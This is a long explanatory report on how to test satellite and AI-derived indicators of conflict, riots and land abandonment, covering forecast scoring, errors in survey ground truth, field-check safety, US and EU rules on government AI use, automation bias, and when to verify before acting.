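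Those visits were good evidence about the buildings, but they couldn't rule out weapons elsewhere, since inspectors went mainly to places that someone already suspected. Weapons, unlike fields, can also be moved before an inspector arrives. Many American analysts already assumed that Iraq was hiding its weapons, so they could explain any clean inspection as successful concealment rather than as evidence against the original reading. The invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country for the US government, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that production had resumed.

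## What ground checks cannot settle, and what is done where access is impossible

A visit can confirm that a field is abandoned, but not that a neighbourhood has a 30% risk of a riot next month. To test that forecast, someone has to record it in advance and compare it with what happens. Ground data may also be wrong about present conditions, and some places are too dangerous to visit.

### Scoring a forecast

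Forecasters need to submit their predictions before the period begins, because a developer who knows the outcome can keep adjusting a model until it fits, often without meaning to cheat. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with this rule, in which thirteen teams had until 23 June 2024 to forecast deaths in armed conflict for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. ACLED (2024) also publishes monthly forecasts of political violence, with a report on how accurate the previous month's forecast was.

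The most common measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Zero is the best possible score and 1 the worst. Here are four invented forecasts.

| District | Forecast risk of a riot | Riot? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
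| B | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| C | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |
| D | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 0.50, so the score is 0.125. Someone who knew only that one district in four would have a riot, and wrote 0.25 for each, would have scored 0.188, so the forecaster seems to know more than that. But four forecasts are far too few to judge anybody, because if the riot had broken out in B instead of A, the score would have been 0.225, worse than the simple guess.

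If the true risk is q, the expected score for a forecast of p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse. Even a forecaster who always gives the true risk has an expected score of 0.25 in a district with a 50% risk and 0.09 in one with a 10% risk. For this reason Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against comparing scores from different populations. A model for a calm country will usually get a better score than an equally good model for a violent one.

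### Why rare events need many forecasts

When events are rare, a bad forecast affects the score far less than chance does. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) calculated how often scores could separate two forecasts for a map of 10,000 cells, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of an earthquake. One forecast gave the true risk, and the other gave a third of it. Allowing for chance, the Brier score failed to separate them 79% of the time. The logarithmic score, which gives a heavier penalty to forecasts near zero when an event occurs, failed 70% of the time.

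Conflict data are similarly sparse. Hegre and colleagues report that 87% of country-months had no deaths, as did 99% of monthly records for squares about 55 kilometres wide. They note that one year gives limited data for scoring, so they also asked for forecasts of 2018 to 2023, a weaker test because the outcomes were already known. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the contest, reports that the organisers' own benchmark model led the rankings in February 2025. In a previous contest, always predicting no change beat most of the entries on common measures.

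Tuning a model to scores of this kind also makes it less likely to predict new conflicts, which officials most want to be warned about. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) explains that a model tuned to minimise its overall error is unlikely to predict an outbreak, because the gain from correctly predicting such a rare event is small compared with the risk of a false alarm. The paper suggests scoring outbreaks separately.

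The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, forecasts where mass killings will begin. *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* reports that when the project ran its model on the years since 1994, the yearly lists of 30 high-risk countries included the countries where 21 of the 33 outbreaks occurred. Treating every country with a risk of 4% or more as an alarm produced about twenty false alarms per outbreak. These figures date from 2020, when only three outbreaks had occurred since the project's first forecast in 2015.

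Many of those false alarms may have been reasonable forecasts. The model put Sierra Leone's risk above 10% from 1994 to 2003, and no new mass killing began there. If the risk in each two-year window was exactly 10%, the chance of five windows in a row without a new mass killing was 0.9⁵, or 59%, so their absence is little evidence against the model. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes alarms in north-eastern Nigeria that looked false after the armed group Boko Haram retreated in 2015, until violence returned.

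Even a long record may stop being relevant. The Early Warning Project's *Uncertainty of Our Model's Results* explains that a risk estimate describes how often similar countries saw mass killings in the past. If the causes have changed since then, the project has no straightforward way to say how uncertain the estimate has become.

### When a warning changes the outcome

Suppose a model correctly gives each of ten districts a 60% risk of riots, and officials send mediators, who halve the risk. On average, three districts will then have riots instead of six. The model's correct forecasts get an expected Brier score of 0.30, where lower is better, while a forecast of 30% for every district gets 0.21. The model's expected score would be even worse if the mediators reduced the risk further.

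A forecast can also help cause what it predicts. Police who arrive in a district because of a warning may provoke a confrontation, and journalists who follow them may report an incident that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, concludes that observational data can't provide the comparison needed to separate a forecast's error from its effect.

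Officials tend to act where they have other reasons to worry, so scoring only the districts where nobody acted doesn't solve this. A government could instead run the model for a year with the forecasts sealed, but it would then be ignoring warnings that might be right. If it has more high-risk districts than mediators, it could choose at random which of them get help and score the forecasts in the others.

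### Errors in the ground data

Much of the ground truth for poverty maps in Africa comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS). To protect the people interviewed, the organisers move each survey point in a random direction before publishing it, by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 5 in the countryside, or up to 10 for one rural point in a hundred. *Modeling Urban/Rural Fractions in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2022) shows an urban point from Blantyre, in Malawi, that ended up in the mountains. A model trained on that point receives a picture of a mountainside labelled "urban".

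Pettersson and Daoud (2025), in *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping*, tried to correct for this. They first predicted household wealth at about 16,600 survey points in 25 countries from a summary of the ground within 500 metres of each published point. Roughly nine in ten rural points had been moved farther than that, but the model still reached an R² of 0.546, presumably because neighbouring villages tend to be similarly rich or poor. To correct for the movement, they spread each wealth label over all the known settlements where the survey could have taken place, and R² fell to 0.465.

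They blame an incomplete list of settlements and not weighting settlements by population. Their formula may also have contributed, since it treats nearly all settlements within the usual radius as equally likely to be the true one. But the DHS draws the distance at random, so a settlement half a kilometre from the published point is eight times as likely to be the true one as a settlement of equal size 4 kilometres away.

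Other attempts have gone better. Altay, Paige and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Jittering on Raster- and Distance-based Geostatistical Analyses of DHS Data*, found in a simulation based on a Nigerian survey that allowing for the displacement improved predictions. To test its map, *A High Resolution Urban and Rural Settlement Map of Africa* (2024) drew 20 possible true positions for every survey point and pooled the results. This shows how far the accuracy figure depends on the real positions, though it doesn't recover them.

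Errors in the test data can make a good model look poor. Burke and colleagues describe a model that estimated maize yields in Uganda from satellite images. Its estimates explained only 25% of the variation in harvests from 8-by-8-metre squares in 125 fields. The yield of one square can differ a lot from that of the whole field. When researchers compared the estimates with complete harvests from a smaller number of fields, the model performed about twice as well.

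If the errors in the ground data are random, the share of variation a model appears to explain equals the share of true variation it explains multiplied by the share of variation in the ground data that is real. If a model explains 80% of the true differences between villages, but half the variation in the survey is error, the model will appear to explain only 40%. In simulations with wealth data from thousands of African villages, Burke and colleagues added errors by displacing coordinates, shrinking samples and misreporting possessions. As they added more error, models trained on the degraded data scored steadily worse on equally degraded test data, but almost as well as before on the original data. A small set of very accurate measurements reserved for testing can therefore be more useful than a large set of poor ones.

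This applies only to random errors. If the errors correlate with something visible in the images, as they can with labels derived from the news, a model can learn them and appear more accurate than it is.

Inspectors' mistakes are especially damaging when the condition is rare. Suppose a perfect map marks 100 abandoned fields out of 1,000, and inspectors misjudge 5% of the fields in each group. They confirm 95 of the marked fields and wrongly report 45 of the other 900 as abandoned. The map's recall then appears to be 95 out of 140, or 68%, even though the map found every abandoned field. A second opinion on every unmarked field reported as abandoned would remove most of this error.

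If a model is checked against an old survey, it will count as wrong when it correctly detects a later change, such as people fleeing a village. Burke and colleagues reported in 2022 that 34% of African countries had gone more than 15 years without a new agricultural survey.

People who give information may also have a reason to distort it. Across the crop studies that Burke and colleagues reviewed, models agreed much better with measured harvests than with what farmers reported. Some farmers may have misremembered and others may have changed their answers because of taxes or aid, and the comparison can't separate the two. Asking a second person helps only if that person has different interests, since two landowners worried about their land titles will probably give the same answer. Governments also have an interest in what gets reported, and some have made it a crime to publish independent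 estimates of important economic figures, though they later reversed those laws.

### Danger and consent

A local worker who carries satellite images and a list of coordinates through a checkpoint may look like a spotter for the other side. A farmer whose neighbours see him talking to the worker can face questions after the worker leaves. The finished data also carry risks, because an armed group could use a verified list of fields whose owners have fled to find land to seize.

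Published findings can put people in danger even if they contain no names. In 2012 Harvard's Satellite Sentinel Project published a report on road construction and troop deployments in southern Sudan. Nathaniel Raymond, who worked on the project, told XCEPT that the report contributed to rebels kidnapping 29 Chinese road builders. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) describes how a forecast made to guide aid to displaced families could also show attackers where those families will gather.

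Much of the existing guidance was written with individuals in mind. The Red Cross's professional standards for protection work call for informed consent and for weighing the risks before collecting information from people. Raymond argues that university ethics boards look for data that identify a person and overlook data that identify a group, such as the ethnicity of a village. A villager who consents to her own interview can't consent for everyone else who appears on the map. The UN humanitarian office's guidelines on data responsibility do cover sensitive data that aren't personal.

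Sometimes the safest choice is to leave a place unchecked and report the resulting uncertainty. Suppose inspectors draw 50 flagged fields at random, can safely reach 30, and find 24 of those abandoned. Precision is 80% among the fields they reached, but it may differ among the other 20, which are probably closer to the fighting. Precision in the whole sample could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the unreached fields are abandoned, to 88%, if all of them are.

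### Substitutes for a visit

If a model marks a village as burned and nobody can go there, an analyst can order a sharper image. In the Tigray case described earlier, investigators working during a communications blackout started from a NASA alert for a single fire in the middle of a road and requested a high-resolution image of the spot. An analyst can usually confirm from such an image that roofs are missing, and perhaps that the damage follows a pattern. The image does not show damage inside a building with an intact roof, or who caused the damage.

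Radar can narrow down when a building collapsed, even under cloud, and can show vehicles gathering at night. According to XCEPT, academics who combined radar images with road-traffic data were the first to spot, in February 2022, that Russian troops on Ukraine's border were preparing to invade. But radar doesn't record the colour of a surface, so it's a poor way to tell a burned house from a bulldozed one.

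Photographs and videos from the ground can show details that satellite images miss, such as a building's charred interior or the uniforms of the men outside it. To locate a video, investigators match fixed features such as a minaret, a ridge line or a bend in the road with satellite images. The date is harder to establish, because people repost old footage as new. Shadows can indicate the time of day, and a video that shows a building absent from satellite images until last month must be recent. Fabricated video is now easy to make, so a clip with no known source deserves little weight unless independent evidence supports it. If a village has no phone signal, a lack of footage does not show that nothing happened there.

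Phone surveys are better for finding out why a field is bare. An interviewer can ask when the family last planted, whether they left, and whether they mean to return, which no image can show. The sample leaves out people without phones and many who changed their numbers when they fled, and the interviewer can't tell who is listening at the other end. Phone surveys are impossible in a communications blackout like Tigray's.

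A network of local contacts can answer the same questions and sometimes identify the attackers. Contacts can visit places that outsiders can't, although this shifts the danger to them. Because an organisation usually finds new contacts through existing ones, they may all support the same political side, and several may be repeating the same rumour. It helps to ask contacts what they saw themselves and to record that separately from what they heard.

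These methods work best together when their errors have different causes. A sharper image and a witness's account are unlikely to be wrong about a burned house in the same way, but two satellite images may well be.

### When the standard is another image

Many studies of war damage take their ground truth from images. In *Monitoring war destruction from space using machine learning* (2021), Mueller, Groeger and colleagues trained a network to find destroyed buildings in six Syrian cities. They divided images with pixels of about 50 centimetres into patches 32 metres wide. The labels came from UNOSAT, whose analysts had marked destroyed buildings by inspecting satellite images. Mueller and colleagues used only the "destroyed" category, because lesser damage wasn't always visible from above.

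The researchers were unusually open about the effect of the base rate. Average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall, was 0.86 when half the test patches showed destruction, but 0.24 at the real proportion of about 2%. A second model, which also used the scores of neighbouring patches and of the same patch on earlier and later dates, raised it to 0.43. Results ranged from 0.12 in Daraa to 0.68 in Hama. The improvement came mostly from the other dates, so someone monitoring a city live, without later images, couldn't expect the full gain. Neighbouring patches could also be split between the training and test data, which may have inflated the figures.

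All these figures measure agreement with UNOSAT's analysts. If a shell gutted a block of flats but left the roof in place, the analysts and the network would probably both have missed the damage, and the test would count the network as right. If the network found a ruin that the analysts had overlooked, the test would count a false alarm. The published precision could therefore be too high or too low.

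Mueller and colleagues ran one check that didn't rely on anyone reading images. They took 731 bombings with precise locations from Liveuamap, a website that maps reported events, and found that the network's destruction scores at those places rose by 29% or 37% afterwards, depending on the version of the model. This is good evidence that the network responds to real attacks, but it doesn't give an error rate, because many bombs destroy no building and many bombings go unreported.

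The study of fires in Sudan made more use of people on the ground. In *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning and Satellite Imagery*, Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart (2025) trained a network without fire labels to compress small image tiles into 128 numbers each. To look for a fire, they compressed a tile from before the incident and one from after it, then measured the angle between the two sets of numbers. A large angle means the ground has changed. For comparison, they also measured the angle between the two tiles' raw pixel values. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision, for both methods, and the network's precision and recall at one threshold.

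| Site | Raw pixels | Network | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandahar Market, Omdurman | 0.58 | 0.75 | 71% | 74% |
| El Fasher | 0.45 | 0.70 | 63% | 70% |
| Jaranga | 0.42 | 0.63 | 61% | 66% |
| Muqrin | 0.67 | 0.93 | 90% | 94% |
| Sarafaya | 0.69 | 0.92 | 91% | 94% |

For the standard, evidence of a fire at each site came from human rights reports, ACLED and the Sudan Human Rights Hub's interviews with people affected by the attacks, who gave informed consent. At least three analysts decided which tiles had burned by examining the same Planet images that the network used, and they agreed more than 90% of the time. The team also compared the incidents with heat readings from other satellites. So the study has independent evidence that there was a fire in Muqrin, but a burned courtyard too small to show up in the image could be missing from both the network's output and the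 standard.

Atwal and colleagues picked all five sites because someone had reported a fire there, so the results don't show how many false alarms the network would raise across a region where most tiles haven't burned, or how it would handle the dry-season farm fires discussed earlier. At the five sites, debris and burn marks from earlier incidents caused most of the false alarms. The published margins of error, about two percentage points, also look too small, because Jaranga covers 1.5 square kilometres, which fits only about 170 tiles without overlap.

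Some of these doubts could be settled after the fighting stops. Mueller and colleagues found hardly any reconstruction in the areas they studied between 2013 and 2017, so a team arriving years later could still have checked the map against the rubble. Burned fields are harder to check later because one planting can erase the evidence. An agency that expects to regain access can save its dated maps now and randomly select the places it will visit, before anyone knows which ones would make the model look good.

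## What government rules require before an indicator is acted on

The AI rules described below mostly require testing, paperwork and a person who takes responsibility. None of them requires an official to send anyone into the field before acting on an indicator. The requirements depend more on who uses an indicator than on how reliable it is, so the same riot map could be subject to detailed public rules at a civilian agency and largely unpublished ones at an intelligence agency.

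### US civilian agencies

The main rule is the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health and safety, or access to government services. The memorandum was still guiding agencies in October 2026, when FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security had aligned parts of its AI policy with it.

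The Office of Management and Budget presumes that some uses are high-impact, including crime forecasts and the detection of violent activity in law enforcement. A federal agency that used a riot score to decide where to send officers would have to follow the extra rules for high-impact uses or document why they don't apply. Indicators used abroad are harder to classify. A map used to decide whether aid workers enter a district affects their safety, so it probably qualifies as high-impact if it is the principal basis for the decision, but it may not if officials treat it as one input alongside embassy reports.

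Agencies have some room to argue about whether an AI use is high-impact. M-25-21 presumes that AI used in pre-employment screening is. Yet in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably doesn't need the extra scrutiny given to high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

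Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The assessment must compare the system's benefits with those of the existing process and explain why the training data suit the purpose. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. After deployment, staff must watch for changes in the context of use, which should include changes in what bare fields indicate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this. They must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements, unless it is a small pilot or has a waiver.

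The tests must reflect "expected real-world outcomes", but M-25-21 doesn't specify where to run them or at what base rate. It separately advises AI buyers to check that suppliers haven't trained on the test data. The riot network would probably pass that check because its developers kept the test images out of training, even though most of the neighbourhoods they show also appeared in the training images.

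Under one testing provision, an agency that has no access to a model or its data must either query the model and observe the outputs, or give the supplier test data and obtain the results. The agency could test the model on a random sample of visited fields to measure its error rate, even if the supplier keeps the model secret.

M-25-21 also allows waivers, but for the high-impact rules it limits them. An agency's chief AI officer must justify each one in writing, renew it every year, report it to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary where the law allows. Homeland Security, which helped to fund the riot network, went further in the directive it released in October. FedScoop reports that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including the ban on improper large-scale tracking of individuals or predictions of their future behaviour. Tom Bowman of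 the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that such a waiver needs no independent review and has no expiry date. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so the limits in M-25-21 should still hold for high-impact systems. The department's own bans are less secure. (The ban on predicting behaviour might not cover a riot score anyway, since the score is about a place.)

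### National security systems

M-25-21 doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and its high-impact rules exempt the intelligence agencies. From October 2024, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) filled much of that gap. Agencies had to warn readers when an analysis they distributed was based solely on AI outputs. They also had to test high-impact systems in a realistic context, check that the data covered the conditions the systems might meet, and train staff not to rely on the systems too much. An indicator used as a principal basis for sending troops somewhere would probably have counted as high-impact.

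President Trump replaced this policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the memorandum that the framework was written to carry out, along with its "associated guidance". NSPM-11 doesn't name the framework, but the framework has almost certainly lapsed as a result.

NSPM-11 requires testing and holds commanders and agency heads accountable, but leaves the details to later documents. A new policy on AI in national security systems was due by 3 September 2026, and standard testing methods were due for internal review by 3 October. NSPM-11 doesn't require anyone to publish the policy, and the testing methods will be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may be unable to find out what an analyst now has to do. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, which would fit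 a model moved to a new country, but it sets no test for this.

The administration says it made the change because earlier rules slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". The Electronic Privacy Information Center objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum offers only token support for civil liberties.

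The duty to warn readers may still apply under a January 2025 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced data, for example with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Agencies must also be able to audit their AI, and staff must be able to challenge and reject its findings. Parts of the directive rely on rules from the 2024 framework, which no longer exists. The labelling and audit duties don't depend on that framework, so they are more likely to remain valid, but NSPM-11 requires agencies to revise all such guidance.

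The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency labels its fully automated reports. In 2024 it also announced a pilot scheme to accredit image-reading models against a common standard, and a course in responsible AI for the people who build and use them. These steps are sensible, but an analyst looking at a particular province still needs to know how often the model is wrong there. The label identifies where a report came from, and accreditation covers the model in general.

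### What "likely" means in an intelligence report

The strongest official requirements on uncertainty are older than the current AI rules. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, applies to US intelligence analysis whether or not a machine helped produce it. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider other plausible explanations. An analyst using a map of abandoned fields, for example, would need to consider seasonal fallow and drought.

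When analysts express a likelihood in words, they must take the words from a fixed scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

An analyst who copied a riot score of 0.95 onto this scale would call a riot site "almost certain" or "very likely". In the earlier invented example, only 41% of places with that score were riot sites once other sites were ten times as common, so the correct word was "unlikely". At a similar base rate, about 15% of alarms from the version of the riot network tested on one image per neighbourhood would be right, so a riot site would be "very unlikely" even after an alarm.

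ICD 203 also forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In intelligence reports, "high confidence" describes the strength of the evidence behind a judgement. Software developers use "confidence" for the model's output, which may have little to do with that strength. An analyst who passes on a "confidence score" without explaining it risks causing the confusion that the rule is meant to prevent.

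Analysts who use a score bought from a contractor still need to identify its source. In December 2024, ODNI set standards for citing commercial and open-source data in intelligence reports, including data from AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an aid department borrows a defence ministry's conflict map, the Act covers that use, but its strict duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses discussed here.

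Whichever date applies, few indicators of instability will count as high-risk. The Act's list mostly covers decisions about individual people, such as whether someone qualifies for public benefits or asylum. Using a district's score to plan diplomacy, as a ministry might, isn't on the list. The score could count as part of a high-risk use if an asylum office's software combined it with an applicant's file to assess the claim.

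For high-risk systems, the Act comes closer than the American rules to addressing the problem of moving a model between regions. It requires training and test data to take account of the geographical setting where the system will operate. A person significantly affected by a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

| Rule | Does it cover an indicator of instability? | Must anyone explain the output? | Must anyone check on the ground? |
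|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Yes, if the indicator is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | No, though agency policies should favour explainable models where possible | No, but tests must reflect real-world outcomes |
| NSPM-11 | Yes, in national security systems | No | No, but it requires testing |
| ICD 203 | Yes, when it supports an intelligence report | Analysts must describe methods and uncertainty, but not a model's inner workings | No, but analysts must identify important gaps |
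| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Rarely | Yes, to a person significantly affected | No |

The law of war comes closest to requiring verification. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but accepts that it must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. "Feasible" is open to interpretation, and a commander may be able to get only another image.

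### Satellite checks on EU farm payments

The EU's farm subsidy rules combine automated image reading with evidence from the ground. Many payments depend on how farmers use their land, for instance whether they mow a meadow by a certain date. Inspectors used to visit a small sample of farms. Since 2023, member states have also had to run an area monitoring system, which follows declared fields through the season, mainly with images from the EU's Sentinel satellites.

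The software compares the satellite images with the farmer's declaration. If the result is unclear or suggests a breach, the paying agency can ask the farmer for a geotagged photograph, which records where and when it was taken. Irish farmers send theirs through an app called AgriSnap. Farmers can correct a claim if they learn of a possible problem in time, and can appeal the final decision if they disagree with it.

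Even a very accurate system will send out many mistaken queries. Suppose that farmers have mown 950,000 of a million meadows, and that the software misses 2% of the mown meadows and wrongly passes 10% of the unmown ones. It then queries 64,000 meadows, and 19,000 of those queries (about 30%) are mistaken. For each mistaken query, a farmer has to walk to the meadow and photograph it, which is tolerable.

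The software also passes 5,000 unmown meadows, and the farmers who are paid for them will not appeal. Appeals correct only the errors that hurt the farmer who appeals, just as visits to flagged fields can't reveal the abandoned fields that a map missed. So the yearly quality assessment that each member state must carry out is as important as the photographs. It compares the system's results for a sample of fields with better evidence, and the state must fix any serious weaknesses it finds.

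The farm system has advantages that a conflict indicator lacks. The agency knows the boundaries of each field and what the farmer claims to have done there. It asks about something that has already happened, and the farmer has a financial reason to answer.

A villager abroad whose district receives a high risk score usually doesn't know that the score exists. If an aid agency keeps its staff away because of the score, the villager receives no decision to appeal. M-25-21 provides for human review and appeals "when appropriate", but the Office of Management and Budget notes that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. NSPM-11 also creates no enforceable rights, and the privacy protections it mentions apply only to American citizens. The EU's right to an explanation doesn't cover systems used only for national security.

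Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, because telling a district why it was flagged could reveal sources or warn an armed group. But it also excludes the people most likely to notice a mistake. An agency could partly make up for this by having an internal reviewer argue the district's side, with access to the images and to people who know the area.

### Do officials overrule the machine?

Nearly all these rules rely on a person to catch the model's errors. That person may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2023 study measuring this bias, Thomas Dratsch, Xue Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using suggestions supposedly from an AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

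| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Satellite analysts do a different job, but they also see a machine's answer while judging ambiguous images.

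In a Dutch experiment published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that 1,345 civil servants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The participants may have been unusually wary of algorithms, because the experiment took place shortly after a national scandal in which the tax authority's use of one had contributed to false accusations of childcare benefit fraud. The experiment only compared the two sources of advice, so it doesn't show whether the civil servants would have spotted a wrong prediction from either.

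The French and Wisconsin officials described earlier often rejected the machine's answer, but they could see from the image when it had wrongly identified a swimming pool or manure patch. An official reviewing a riot score has little besides the score to judge it by, so requiring human oversight will be much less effective for a riot forecast than for a map of burned houses.

Agencies can reduce the bias by having analysts record their own judgement before they see the model's output, for the same reason that field checkers shouldn't know which fields are flagged. This loses some of the speed that made the model attractive, but an agency could do it for a random share of cases and all of the most serious ones.

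### Checking first or acting at once

The case for verification is strongest when acting on an indicator can do harm, for example if a false alarm leads to an air strike or a police operation. Before the Iraq war, a formal duty to resolve contradictions between the satellite readings and the inspectors' findings might not have stopped the invasion, but it would have made the inspectors' evidence harder to ignore.

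Waiting for confirmation can also lead to deaths. Famine forecasters, who rely partly on satellite data about rainfall and vegetation, began warning of a crisis in Somalia in the second half of 2010, but the UN didn't declare a famine until July 2011. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that there were about 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, many of them before the declaration. Better verification rules wouldn't have prevented them all, because the armed group al-Shabaab blocked aid and donors feared breaking counter-terrorism laws. Still, governments that wait until they are certain of a famine will act only after many people have died.

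A simple calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let p be the probability that a warning is right, H the harm done by acting on a false one, and D the harm caused by delay if the warning is true. Acting at once has an expected harm of (1 − p)H, and checking first has an expected harm of pD. If the check is cheap and reliable, it is worth waiting for when

(1 − p)H > pD

The next table uses invented harms, with D set at 100 and p at 15%, as for the riot alarm discussed above.

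| Action | Harm if the warning is false (H) | Expected harm of acting at once | Expected harm of checking first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move food stocks closer | 5 | 4 | 15 | Act at once |
| Withdraw aid workers for a week | 15 | 13 | 15 | Act at once, narrowly |
| Send in armed police | 60 | 51 | 15 | Check first |

If the indicator's precision were 70%, like that of the invented map of abandoned fields, acting at once would be better in all three cases. So an agency that wants to act quickly in a crisis has good reason to pay for ground checks beforehand, while there is time to find out how often its indicator is right.

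The formula doesn't determine how much weight to give each harm. An official who will be blamed for missing a crisis may overestimate D, while people abroad who would suffer from a false alarm have no say in how H is estimated. Checking a forecast first has to mean confirming the present conditions it is based on or asking people in the district what they expect.

### More evidence for decisions that can't be undone

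Several approaches require more evidence when the stakes are higher, but they weigh reversibility differently. M-25-21 and the AI Act classify uses of AI by the interests they affect. This is easy to administer, but it can put a week's delay in a payment in the same class as a permanent loss of benefits.

Economists have a more direct argument for treating irreversible decisions differently. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping an option open has value in itself when better information is coming. A choice that removes the option therefore has to offer more than a slightly better expected result. By this reasoning, a government should demand more evidence for an air strike than for a reconnaissance flight, even if it judges the warning equally likely to be true in both cases. The argument is weaker when waiting also causes irreversible harm, as it does when people are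 starving.

Humanitarian agencies deal with uncertain forecasts by acting in stages. Before the floods in Bangladesh in July 2020, UN agencies had agreed on two triggers. A ten-day forecast of severe flooding started preparations, and a firmer five-day forecast started the distribution of aid. The agencies take only inexpensive steps until they have better evidence, so they lose little money if the flood doesn't come.

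The same approach could work for the World Bank's stabilisation project in eastern Congo. A high score might first prompt staff to call local contacts and get a sharper image, then to move supplies, and to transfer a large sum of money only after people on the ground confirm the warning. Conflict scores have much thinner records to test against than river forecasts, which can be checked against many years of gauge readings. The early stages should therefore include only steps that would do little harm if the warning proved false.

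A staged response works badly if each step makes the next one feel inevitable. Once an agency has moved supplies and put staff on alert, its own activity can seem to confirm the original score. To prevent this, the plan should specify what new evidence each stage requires, and should not count another run of the same model as new evidence.
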